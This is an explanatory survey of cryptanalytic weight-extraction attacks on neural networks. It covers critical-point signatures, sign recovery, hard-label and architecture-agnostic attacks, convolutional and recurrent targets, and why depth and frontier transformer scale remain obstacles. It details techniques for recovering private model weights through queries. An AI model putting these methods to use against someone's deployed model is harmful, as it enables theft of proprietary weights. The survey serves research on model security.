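# Can cryptanalytic weight extraction scale to deep production models and transformers?

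## What does an extraction attack recover, and what access does it need?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, often at great expense, and many owners then keep them private, letting outsiders only send inputs and receive answers. In cryptanalytic extraction, an attacker tries to compute the weights by sending chosen inputs, recording the answers, and solving the resulting equations.

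Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the complete input-output behaviour of a network with sigmoid activations (smooth, S-shaped ones) determines its architecture and weights, apart from some trivial rearrangements. A year earlier, Blum and Rivest had shown that deciding whether some three-neuron network fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that this probably doesn't stop an extraction attack, because the attacker can choose the most informative inputs instead of working from a fixed list.

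Weight extraction is called "cryptanalytic" because *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) argued that it is codebreaking in disguise. A cipher is a public procedure with a secret key, and a standard attack feeds it chosen messages and studies the outputs. Recovering a network's weights is much like recovering that key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen messages, and nobody designs neural networks to do so, so the researchers thought it would be very surprising if networks held up. Their argument is a good reason to expect that attacks exist, but it doesn't show what resources an attack on a large network would need.

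A thief who breaks into the server can copy a model's weight file, which yields every stored number exactly and takes no queries. A competitor can instead use distillation, which means collecting many of the model's answers and training a new model to imitate them. The new model may behave very similarly, but it will have different weights and possibly a different architecture. Cryptanalytic extraction also uses only queries and answers, but it aims to recover something much closer to the weight file.

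High agreement between two models is weak evidence that an attacker has recovered any weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partial weight recovery with training on the target's predicted labels. In one comparison, they ran part of the procedure without access to the target's true weights. The recovered signs became less accurate, but the finished model still agreed closely with the target because the later training made up for the errors. Conversely, accurately recovered weights may not produce a usable classifier if a few others are missing or wrongly assembled.

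### Why a ReLU network gives itself away

Most of this research concerns one simple family, the fully connected ReLU network. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes the numbers coming out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation max(z, 0): positive sums go through unchanged and negative ones become zero. A layer is a row of neurons that all read the same inputs, and "fully connected" means that every neuron reads every output of the layer before. With two hidden layers, the whole network is

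f(x) = A₃ · ReLU(A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where each matrix A holds one layer's weights, one row per neuron, and each b holds the biases. Researchers write the shape as a string of widths, so that 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a single output. The oracle is this function as the attacker sees it, with everything on the right-hand side hidden.

At a given input x, each neuron is either active (positive sum) or inactive. As long as that pattern stays the same, each ReLU multiplies by one or by zero, so the chain of matrices collapses into a single matrix Γ and a single constant β. The network near x is then the linear formula f(x) = Γx + β. If the input moves far enough to switch a neuron, a different linear formula applies. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into flat-sided cells with one linear formula in each. The output has no jumps where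 two cells meet, but its slope changes abruptly.

An input that lies on such a wall, where exactly one neuron's sum is zero, is a critical point of that neuron. To measure how sharply the output bends there, the attacker picks a direction d and a small step h and computes the second difference, f(x + hd) + f(x − hd) − 2f(x). On a linear piece this is zero, because the changes on the two sides cancel. At a critical point, the only change that doesn't cancel is the one that passes through the neuron that switches. For a first-layer neuron with weights w, the second difference equals h · c · |w · d|, where c is a constant that depends on how strongly the neuron's output affects the network's output.

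For example, suppose a network has one neuron and computes f = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂), and the attacker has found the critical point (1, 3), where 3·1 − 3 = 0.

| Direction of the step | f one step forward | f one step back | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| along x₁ | 3h | 0 | 3h |
| along x₂ | 0 | h | h |
| along both at once | 2h | 0 | 2h |

The top two rows show that the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, but not whether the weights have the same sign, because each measurement contains an absolute value. In the last row, two weights of the same sign would have given 4h. The result is 2h, so the weights partly cancel and must have opposite signs. They are 3 and −1, or some multiple of that pair.

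The measurements leave the neuron's scale and sign unknown. If a later layer multiplied this neuron's output by five, all three measurements would be five times larger, but the ratio would be the same. The neuron max(0, −3x₁ + x₂) would also have produced the same table, because the bend shows where the neuron switches between active and inactive but not which side is active. A neuron's incoming weights, up to this unknown scale factor and sign, are called its signature, and finding the active side is called sign recovery. In the toy example, one more query is enough to recover the sign, because f(2, 3) is 3 and the mirror-image neuron would return 0. In a real network, hundreds of other neurons respond to the same step, which makes sign recovery a research problem of its own.

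### From one neuron to a whole network

The attack Carlini et al. published in 2020, which most later work refines, recovers the network's weights one layer at a time.

The attack begins by searching for critical points, where a neuron switches and the output bends. The attacker draws a random line through the input space and measures the slope of the output at both ends of a segment. If the slopes differ, the segment contains at least one critical point, which the attacker locates by repeatedly halving the segment. A faster version fits a straight line to the output on each side, computes where the two lines cross, and queries that point to check that the output has the predicted value. If it doesn't, more than one neuron switched in the segment, and the halving continues.

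Nothing about a critical point tells the attacker which layer its neuron sits in. The way to find out is to treat every point as if it belonged to the first layer and compute a signature from it. Points that really do share a first-layer neuron produce the same signature again and again, while points from deeper neurons mostly produce vectors that match nothing. The attacker keeps the ones that repeat. (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found that this rule becomes unreliable as networks get deeper.)

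Beyond the first layer, the attacker can no longer change a layer's inputs one coordinate at a time, because they control only the input to the network. To recover a neuron in layer five, for example, they take many small random steps around the critical point and use their already extracted copy of the first four layers to compute how each step changes the values entering layer five. They also measure the second difference for each step, then solve the resulting linear equations for the neuron's weights.

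Some of those weights will be missing. At any given input, roughly half the neurons in the preceding layer are inactive and output zero, so the weights that multiply those zeros don't affect the result. Each critical point therefore gives a partial signature, and the attacker merges several. Suppose one point gives (1, −2, ?, 4) and another gives (3, −6, 5, ?). In the two entries they share, the second signature is three times the first, so they very likely describe one neuron at two scales, and together they give (3, −6, 5, 12). Two shared entries could match by coincidence, but real layers offer more of them, which reduces the risk. To fill entries that stay blank, the attacker follows the neuron's critical points through the input space until they reach a region where the inactive neuron in the preceding layer becomes active. Finding the bias then takes little extra work, since the weighted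 sum plus the bias must be zero at any critical point.

The attacker then has to find each neuron's sign. If the layers so far are narrow enough for the attacker to steer the hidden values freely, they can look for one input that raises only the target neuron's sum by a little and another that lowers it by as much. The input that leaves the network's output unchanged is on the neuron's inactive side. Otherwise, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in the layer, which doubles the work with each extra neuron. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a "neuron wiggle", a small change to the input chosen to move the target neuron's sum a lot and the other neurons' sums little. The change reaches the output only on the active side, because the ReLU blocks it on the inactive side. A single wiggle can give the wrong sign, so they repeated the test at 200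 inputs per neuron and inferred the sign statistically.

Once the attacker has recovered a layer's signatures, biases and signs, they treat its outputs as the known inputs of a shorter network and repeat the process. The last layer has no activation, so they can recover its weights by ordinary least squares on answers already collected.

### What counts as success

Even a perfect extraction will not reproduce the weight file number for number, because different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the corresponding columns in the next layer's matrix, leaves the function unchanged. So does dividing a neuron's incoming weights by three and multiplying its outgoing weights by three, since max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) equals 3 · max(0, x₁ − x₂/3). A query attack cannot detect these differences and does not need to. Liu and his co-authors explain that the attacker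 computes each new layer using the earlier layers already recovered, so the new weights come out reordered and rescaled to fit them, and the last layer corrects the overall scale.

However, a later layer generally cannot undo a flipped sign. With z = 2, for example, max(0, −z) is 0 while −max(0, z) is −2. So an attacker has to find every sign, even though they can ignore an unknown scale factor.

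Researchers therefore judge an extraction by functional equivalence, meaning that the copy gives the same outputs as the target. Carlini and colleagues call a copy g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to the target f on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for x drawn from that set. The term covers copies of widely varying quality, so both ε and δ are worth checking in any paper that uses it. Liu and colleagues, who divide the error by the size of the output, report an error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space for an eight-layer network, so δ is 0.27. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, use "functional equivalence" for a copy that gives the same raw output on every possible input.

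### What the attacker has to be given

Since 2020, most attacks on numerical outputs have assumed that the target is a fully connected ReLU network whose architecture the attacker knows, that the attacker can submit any real-valued input, and that the oracle computes in 64-bit arithmetic and returns its raw numerical output. The method above relies on each of these assumptions to some extent.

The attacker uses the architecture to decide how many neurons to recover from each layer. Deeper neurons also produce a few matching signatures by accident, so the attacker ranks the groups of matches by size and keeps as many as the layer has neurons. Shen and colleagues have shown that the attacker can find this number, the layer's width, during the attack by guessing one neuron, then two, then three. Once the guess is too high, the weight vectors the attacker computes for the following layer end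 in zeros, one for each excess neuron. They report complete attacks of this kind on a range of ReLU networks, so keeping the architecture secret seems to offer little protection, at least for this family.

Requiring fully connected layers is a mild restriction, because a convolution (the sliding filter of image networks) is a matrix multiplication with many zeros and repeated entries. Canales-Martínez and his co-authors do exclude connections that skip a layer. The need to choose inputs freely is a more serious restriction. The attacker must be able to submit vectors that may not resemble any training data, and to vary them in steps far smaller than the gap between two brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A service that accepts only text, or only 8-bit images, allows neither. The attack needs 64-bit arithmetic because the second difference subtracts nearly equal numbers, so the leading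 digits cancel and only the trailing ones carry the information.

Cryptanalytic extraction is not limited to ReLU networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) counts networks with the smooth activations GELU and SiLU among those that earlier attacks had already recovered. In 2020 ReLU had seemed essential because the method relied on finding bends in the activation, which smooth activations lack.

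Some experiments used more access than this list includes. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed the signatures were known and tested only the recovery of signs. Biswas and colleagues disclose that their program read the target's gradients, hidden values and true weights at several stages, and they call the result assisted extraction. An end-to-end extraction uses only queries, and it recovers each layer using the attacker's own, slightly imperfect copy of the earlier ones. The two kinds of result are not comparable, though tables of extracted networks often list them side by side.

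### How much of the answer the attacker sees

A common scale ranks interfaces by how much they return, in five steps: the winning class alone, the winning class with its probability, the top few classes with their probabilities, the probabilities of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Most of the attacks described so far use logits (raw-output access). According to Canales-Martínez and colleagues, full probabilities are nearly as good, because softmax is smooth and the bends from the ReLUs can still be detected in its output.

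Hard-label access gives the attacker the least information, because the oracle returns only the winning class. One answer from a ten-class classifier carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, compared with 64 bits for each logit, though this limit does not by itself determine how many queries an attack needs. A bigger problem for the attacker is that critical points can no longer be detected by comparing nearby outputs. If the network returns "dog" on both sides of a critical point, there is no difference to measure. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, get around this by using the boundary between two classes, which can be located from labels. The boundary is flat inside a cell and generally bends where it crosses into the next one. An attacker who follows it until it changes direction reaches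 a point that is on the boundary and also critical for some neuron, which they call a dual point. From enough dual points, they recover signatures and signs using labels alone.

Labels leave more of the last layer undetermined than logits do. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which one is largest, so the label stays the same. The attacker therefore gets a classifier that makes the same decisions as the target but can't recover the target's own output weights.

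Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each position, the model compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the positions it may draw on, uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the "value" vectors using those weights. The second part, the feed-forward network (FFN), processes each position separately. In its plain form it computes W₂ · φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is a fully connected network with one hidden layer, except that φ is usually a smooth function such as GELU, roughly a ReLU with a rounded corner. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector through a residual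 connection. Layer normalization, usually placed before each part, shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. After the last block, a final matrix converts each vector into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token.

An outsider using such a model's interface cannot input arbitrary real-valued vectors, and sees an FFN's output only after later parts of the model have transformed it. The 2026 attacks on transformer parts assume block-level access, in which the attacker sends vectors directly into one internal part and reads that part's output. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, suggest that this could arise where an FFN can be run as a separate module, or where a deployment splits the model's computation. With this access, the attacker can remove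 the effect of a residual connection by subtracting the vector they sent. Customers of ordinary language-model services don't have this access, and Shi and Fu, whose attack depends on it, say that nobody yet knows how to derive the necessary internal responses from a model's final outputs.

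## Which networks have been extracted, and how do they compare with frontier models?

Researchers have mostly tested extraction on small networks, many of them image classifiers. Some were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 × 28 grey pixels, so these networks have 784 inputs. Others were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and have 3,072 inputs because each image is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel.

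The table below lists the main results for fully connected ReLU networks. One row comes from *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024), which combined the 2020 method for signatures with the later method for signs and ran the whole attack. A network shape of "256×8" means eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Years are for conference publication, except for Shen and colleagues' preprint. A dash means that the comparison in Carlini and colleagues' hard-label paper gives no figure.

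| Work | Network | Parameters | Access | Queries | Error | End-to-end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | raw output | 2^21.5 (3.0 million) | at most 2^-24.7 | yes |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | raw output | 2^18.5 (371,000) | at most 2^-40.4 | yes |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | raw output | 2^17.8 (228,000) | at most 2^-23.4 | yes |
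| Foerster and colleagues, 2024 | 100-50-50-1 | 7,650 | raw output | – | – | yes |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2024 | 3072-256×8-10 | about 1.2 million | raw output | – | – | no: signs only, signatures assumed known |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2025 | 3072-256×3-64-10 | 935,370 | hard label | – | – | reported as complete |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 784-8×8-1 and 3072-8×8-1 | about 6,700 and 25,000 | raw output | 2^27.6 and 2^29.7, with each layer attacked separately | relative error at most 0.00036 on 73% of inputs | yes |
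| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | 784-64-64-10 | about 55,000 | raw output, unknown architecture | 2^23.0 (8.4 million) | at most 2^-26.2 | yes |

The network in the first row has the same shape as one attacked earlier with 1.2 million queries. That attack produced a copy whose output could be wrong by about 34. Carlini and colleagues used two and a half times as many queries and reduced the worst-case error to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, in under an hour.

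### What a parameter count leaves out

That 100,480-parameter network has only one hidden layer. All but 128 of its weights (784 × 128 = 100,352) connect the input pixels to that layer. These weights are the easiest to recover because the attacker controls the pixels directly. Foerster and colleagues note that the largest network with two or three hidden layers in the 2020 experiments had just 4,020 parameters.

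Image inputs also inflate the parameter count of deeper networks. Liu and colleagues attacked two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network has nearly four times as many parameters only because its images contain more numbers. Both networks have 64 hidden neurons and 456 weights beyond the first layer. The comparison by Carlini and colleagues includes a more extreme case, a 2024 hard-label attack on a network with 1,024 inputs and four hidden neurons. Almost all of that network's roughly 2,000 parameters are in its first layer.

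The network in the 2025 hard-label attack is a more serious target. It has 832 neurons in four hidden layers. About 84% of its parameters are in the first layer, but the later layers still have nearly 150,000. No other complete extraction in the table comes close. However, the result may be weaker evidence about depth than it seems. Liu and colleagues point out that the fourth hidden layer is very contractive (it reduces 256 values to 64), so the problems they found in the deeper layers of other networks don't arise there. They also describe their own attack as the first end-to-end extraction to run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with every added neuron. That claim is hard to reconcile with a complete polynomial-time extraction published a year earlier, which is why the table says "reported as complete".

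The largest count in the table, 1.2 million, is the most misleading, because Canales-Martínez and colleagues had to find only the signs. There were 8 × 256 = 2,048 signs of one bit each, so the attack recovered 256 bytes of information about the network. It was still an advance, since the 2020 method would have had to search up to 2^256 combinations of signs for each layer, while the new one found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. But the experiment did not show that anyone could obtain the signatures of such a network.

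Even sign recovery was less reliable than the headline result suggested. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the same network with a total budget of one million critical points, instead of 200 per neuron. The neuron wiggle got 15 signs wrong. Their improved method got every sign right, though they too assumed that all the preceding weights were correct. One wrong sign usually ruins signature recovery in the next layer, so 15 errors would be a serious problem in an end-to-end run.

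A high percentage of recovered weights can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues attacked each layer of their MNIST network separately, treating all earlier layers as perfectly known, and recovered 99.71% of the weights that can affect the output, missing 19. A weight affects the output only where the two neurons it connects are both active. The inputs where this holds for at least one of the 19 missed weights make up about a quarter of the input space.

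### Other kinds of network

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the attacks beyond fully connected ReLU networks of known shape, mostly without making the targets much bigger.

PReLU is a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative sums by a learned slope a instead of replacing them with zero. A PReLU network still consists of linear pieces with sharp bends between them, so most of the techniques for extracting ReLU networks still apply. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) extracted such networks end-to-end, including some trained on MNIST. They did this using raw outputs, and also using only the top few probability scores.

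Earlier attacks on PReLU networks required every slope to be below 1, and they failed on expansive networks, in which some layer has more neurons than inputs. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, removed both limits in the hard-label setting and tested their attack on several hundred expansive networks. To remove the first limit they used a symmetry that they call "flip-and-scaling". The arithmetic behind such a symmetry is short. Take a neuron with slope 0.25, which turns 4 into 4 and −4 into −1. Now flip the signs of its incoming weights, change the slope to 4, and multiply the result by −0.25. An input of 4 becomes −4, then −16, then 4 again, while an input of −4 becomes 4, stays 4, and ends as −1. The two neurons compute the same function, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the owner trained. With ordinary ReLU this trick is impossible,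 because the slope is zero and the flipped neuron has lost the information. (Smooth activations give no effective protection either, according to Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*.)

Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on convolutional networks without modification, because a convolution is a special kind of fully connected layer. The difficulty comes from pooling, which many convolutional networks use to shrink the image between layers. Average pooling replaces each small patch of values with its mean, a linear operation that adds no new bends. Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, handled average pooling using labels alone. Their experiments included LeNet-5, a 1998 digit-reading network with about 60,000 parameters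 in its original form. Their worst relative error was 2^-17.75, or about five parts in a million.

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, which hides many of the critical points an attacker would look for. If a neuron switches on while a neighbour in the same patch has a larger output, nothing changes downstream. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses points where two neurons in a patch tie for the largest value. At a tie, a tiny change to the input switches the output from one neuron to the other, which also makes a bend. The size of the bend depends on the difference between the two neurons' weights. Both use the same filter at different positions, so the attacker can set up equations for the filter and solve them. These ties are much more common than usable ReLU critical points. They don't reveal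 the sign or the bias, but one ReLU critical point is enough to supply both. The experiments covered several networks trained on random data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, including modern adaptations of LeNet-5.

In *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) worked layer by layer on deeper convolutional networks in the style of VGG, a family of image classifiers built from long stacks of small filters.

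Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and use the same weights at every step, so a sequence of 1,000 items passes through those weights 1,000 times. In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) controlled the inputs to make the recurrent network behave like an ordinary one whose depth depends on the number of recurrent layers, not the length of the sequence. The weights recovered for the previous and current steps may list the neurons in different orders and at different scales, so the attacker has to align them before reusing the weights. The attack worked end-to-end on five architectures with up to three recurrent layers, from raw outputs and from labels. In another raw-output experiment, they extended the sequence length from 20 to 1,024 while keeping the same target parameters.

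Several of these attacks still assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Shen and colleagues have removed that assumption for fully connected networks. The largest target in their printed results is the 784-64-64-10 network in the table, which took their faster method 44 minutes and their slower one about two and a half hours. When they tested the slower method on three smaller networks, they supplied the correct signs, so those runs were not fully end-to-end.

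The attacker also has to know when to stop looking for hidden layers. Shen and colleagues use the fact that a neuron in the last hidden layer has a fixed effect on the output, because only one set of constant weights lies between them. An earlier neuron's effect varies from one critical point to another, depending on which later neurons are active. In a test on a network with three hidden layers, their measure of this variation was 0.99 for the first layer, 0.81 for the second, and 0.00000016 for the third.

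In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the same for convolutional networks, which have more details to recover. Most of these details can be read from the pattern of zeros in a recovered weight vector. If the nonzero entries form a 5 × 5 square, the filter is probably 5 × 5. The spacing between squares gives the distance the filter moves at each step, and squares cut off at the edge of the image show zero padding. Ties between neurons reveal max pooling and the size of its patches.

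They recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, up to a LeNet-5 variant with two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, and a purpose-built network with three convolutional layers of different designs. For a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, the whole attack took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. Finding the architecture took 17 seconds and about 214,000 of those queries.

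### The distance to frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and the leading language models among them are large transformers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of parameters, layers or neurons in their frontier models, so a comparison has to use models released with their weights and a configuration file that lists their dimensions. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B this way in July 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. All three are older than the leading models of October 2026, so the figures below give the rough scale of the gap, not its current size.

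| Model | Parameters | Transformer blocks | Width | Format of the released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 16-bit |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active per token | 61 | 7,168 | mostly 8-bit |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion, of which 32 billion are active per token | 61 | 7,168 | mostly 8-bit |

"Width" here means the length of the vector passed from block to block. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use only a fraction of their parameters for each token because most of their blocks contain hundreds of feed-forward networks, called experts. A small routing layer picks a few of them for each token.

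DeepSeek-V3 has about 700,000 times as many parameters as the 935,370-parameter network from the hard-label attack, and almost seven million times as many as the largest network extracted in 2020. A single FFN weight matrix in Llama 3.1 405B measures 16,384 by 53,248, so it contains about 870 million weights, more than 900 times as many as the entire hard-label network. The experts in DeepSeek-V3 are much smaller, but each still has about 44 million weights.

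The depth gap looks much smaller. The deepest end-to-end extraction reached eight hidden layers, and these models have 61 or 126 blocks. Counting attention and the FFN separately gives 122 or 252 sequential stages, roughly 15 to 30 times the record. The comparison is loose, because transformer blocks have residual connections and the extracted networks don't. The small ratio also gives an attacker little reason for optimism, because the record for end-to-end extraction from raw outputs has risen by only five layers since the 2020 paper, whose deepest network had three hidden layers. The eight-layer networks are also narrower than that three-layer network.

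Width is harder to summarise because it has to be read together with depth. The widest hidden layers in the table have 256 neurons. The three transformers have widths of 7,168 or 16,384, and each FFN in the Llama model has 53,248 neurons, which makes them 28 to 208 times wider. But the 256-neuron layers come from the hard-label attack and from the experiment that recovered only signs. Among the end-to-end extractions from raw outputs, the widest layer has 128 neurons in a network with one hidden layer, 64 with two, and only 8 with eight. An attack on a frontier model would need to handle great width and great depth at once, but in the end-to-end results so far, the deeper networks have been narrower.

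The extracted networks are close to frontier models only in their number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers, a little under half the width of DeepSeek-V3. However, customers can't directly set the values in a language model's vectors through an ordinary text interface.

Frontier models use fewer digits than the networks in these experiments. The standard attack's 64-bit arithmetic has about 16 significant decimal digits, compared with two or three for the 16-bit Llama weights and about one for the 8-bit weights of the other two models. An attacker would have fewer digits to recover for each weight, but coarse arithmetic can also hide the small differences that the attack needs. However, a model can do part of its arithmetic at higher precision than it uses for storage, as DeepSeek-V3 does.

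## Why does each further layer make extraction harder?

Before 2025, no attack on raw outputs had recovered a network's weights beyond the third hidden layer. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster and her co-authors timed each part of the combined attack and found that the bottleneck was recovering the signatures. In their larger networks, finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time. Researchers had at first blamed the search for signs, so deeper networks had seemed within reach once the neuron wiggle replaced it.

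Their most informative target was a 784-16×8-1 network trained on MNIST. Extracting layer 2 took about eight minutes. They stopped the attack on layer 4 after 36 hours, when it had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons. After 36 hours on layer 8, it had recovered none. According to Liu and colleagues, these runs assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier layers, so errors carried over from those layers can't explain the failure.

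Depth also slowed down the attack on early layers. Layer 2 took 19 seconds in a network with only two hidden layers of 16 neurons, compared with eight minutes in the deeper network, although it had the same number of weights in both. However, the timings can vary widely with the attack's random seed alone. On a network with three hidden layers, one run recovered layer 2 correctly in 54 seconds, while three others each took over 1,000 seconds and got between 4 and 10 neurons wrong.

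Liu and colleagues argue that the method was incomplete, so more computing time alone would not have fixed it. They found several separate faults, all of which get worse with depth.

### Too few independent equations

When the attacker works on a neuron in layer i, each small step around a critical point gives one equation for that neuron's weights. The attacker needs as many independent equations as there are active neurons in layer i − 1, and an earlier layer can make that impossible because every change to the input passes through it first. If only two neurons are active in layer 1, the changes in every later layer are combinations of just two numbers, however many neurons are active there.

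Suppose a step changes the two active neurons in layer 1 by u and v, and the three active neurons in layer 2 then change by u, v and u + v. A layer-3 neuron with weights (1, 2, 3) changes by u + 2v + 3(u + v), which is 4u + 5v. A neuron with weights (4, 5, 0) also changes by 4u + 5v, so no step around this point can distinguish the two. Infinitely many other sets of weights fit just as well. The equations for the weights are therefore rank-deficient, but the original attack still produced a signature from them, which was wrong.

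Liu and colleagues estimate how often this happens. If s neurons are active in layer i − 1, and X is the number of active neurons in a layer, they put the probability of failure at

1 − P(X ≥ s)^(i−1)

Suppose each layer has an even chance of having at least s active neurons. For a neuron in layer 5, the probability of failure is then 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The formula treats the layers as independent, which is doubtful because the same input drives them all. It also counts layer 4, which has s active neurons by definition, and leaving that layer out would give 88%. Neither detail changes the trend much, since both versions approach certain failure within a few more layers. In the paper's MNIST network with eight layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the critical points in layer 4 gave a unique solution, and the share was even lower in deeper layers.

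Their remedy is to keep every possible solution from one critical point and compare them with the solutions from another. The true weights must be in both sets. At the first point in the example, the possible weights are those with w₁ + w₃ = 4 and w₂ + w₃ = 5. At another critical point of the same neuron, different layer-1 neurons may be active, and the layer-2 outputs might change by u, v and u − v. The neuron then changes by 4u − v, so w₁ + w₃ = 4 and w₂ − w₃ = −1. Only (1, 2, 3) satisfies all these equations.

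The attacker doesn't know in advance whether two points belong to the same neuron, and each point's measurements have their own unknown scale. If there are only as many equations as unknowns, points from two unrelated neurons will usually produce a solution too, and it will be meaningless. Liu and colleagues therefore merge two points only when the usable equations outnumber the unknowns, which makes an accidental solution very unlikely. There are 1 + k + m unknowns, where k and m are the numbers of undetermined directions at the two points and the 1 is their relative scale. The toy example has three equations and three unknowns, so a real attack would reject it and look for more points. With this method, the attack on the MNIST network could use at least 90% of the target layer's critical points. Comparing three sets at a time would make even more of them usable but slow the attack considerably.

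### Deeper neurons that look like the target's

The 2020 attack keeps the signatures that repeat, which works only if points from deeper layers almost never match each other. Liu and colleagues show how such points can match. Suppose the attacker is working on layer 4 and has found two critical points of the same layer-7 neuron. If the same neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 are active at both points, those three layers act as one fixed matrix. The layer-7 neuron then behaves just like a layer-4 neuron whose weights are the layer-7 neuron's weights combined with that matrix, so the two points can produce matching signatures.

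Narrow, deep networks suffer most from this. With eight neurons per layer, there are relatively few activation patterns, so two points often share one. There are also many deeper neurons to cause trouble. An attacker working on layer 4 of an eight-layer network faces 32 neurons in deeper layers and only 8 in the target layer. This may be part of the reason why layer 2 took so much longer in the deeper of the two networks that Foerster and colleagues compared. (In very wide networks, accidental matches become rare, but comparing sets of solutions becomes slow.)

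Liu and colleagues remove the unwanted points in two stages, starting with a test of each critical point. A neuron's boundary stays flat until it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, where it bends. If the point belongs to layer 4, the attacker has already recovered every neuron that could bend its boundary, so they can predict where the boundary goes. They compute 100 places where it should cross the boundaries of known neurons, then query the target to check whether the boundary is there. A single miss means the boundary has bent at an unknown neuron, so the point comes from a deeper layer. A point from a deeper layer can still pass if its boundary doesn't meet an unknown neuron in any of the places tested.

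After merging the remaining points, the attacker looks for groups from deeper neurons. These groups tend to be small, have many blank entries, and match points already rejected. Liu and colleagues discard any group less than a tenth as large as the biggest one. In a network of width 8, they also discard a group if the number of rejected points that match it is more than 10% of the group's size. They discard a group that matches even one rejected point if at least half of its entries are blank.

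None of these tests is conclusive, and the authors chose the thresholds because they worked on networks of this kind. An attacker facing a different network might have to find new thresholds without the true weights to check them against. On layer 4 of the MNIST network, however, the filters reduced 3,000 critical points to groups that all belonged to layer 4, and the one neuron still missing was permanently inactive.

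### One wrong sign spoils the next layer

Foerster and colleagues measured the effect of wrong signs by flipping some in layer 2 of a CIFAR-10 network with eight layers of 128 neurons. Accuracy, measured against the original model, fell to about 95% with one flip, to between 55% and 68% with five flips, and to 27% with 28 flips. A copy with one wrong sign might still be useful as a classifier, but the attacker can't use it to extract the next layer.

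The neuron wiggle makes mistakes when other neurons in the layer have weights similar to the target neuron's. Any change that moves the target's sum then moves theirs too, and their combined effect on the output can hide the target's effect. Foerster and colleagues found that for many networks the number of correct signs stopped rising after 15 to 25 tests per neuron, although Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected that testing more critical points would solve the problem. When Foerster's team made a difficult neuron's weights more similar to those of its neighbours, the tests even agreed strongly on the wrong sign.

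They found that low agreement among the tests can indicate a wrong sign. Typically, more than 75% of the tests agreed for neurons with correct signs, compared with an average of 64% for neurons with wrong signs. They proposed attacking the next layer once for every combination of the doubtful signs and abandoning any attempt that produced errors. Their networks never had more than ten doubtful or wrong neurons, so this required at most 2^10, or 1,024, parallel attempts. But the number of attempts doubles with each doubtful sign, which brings back the exponential search that the wiggle was supposed to eliminate.

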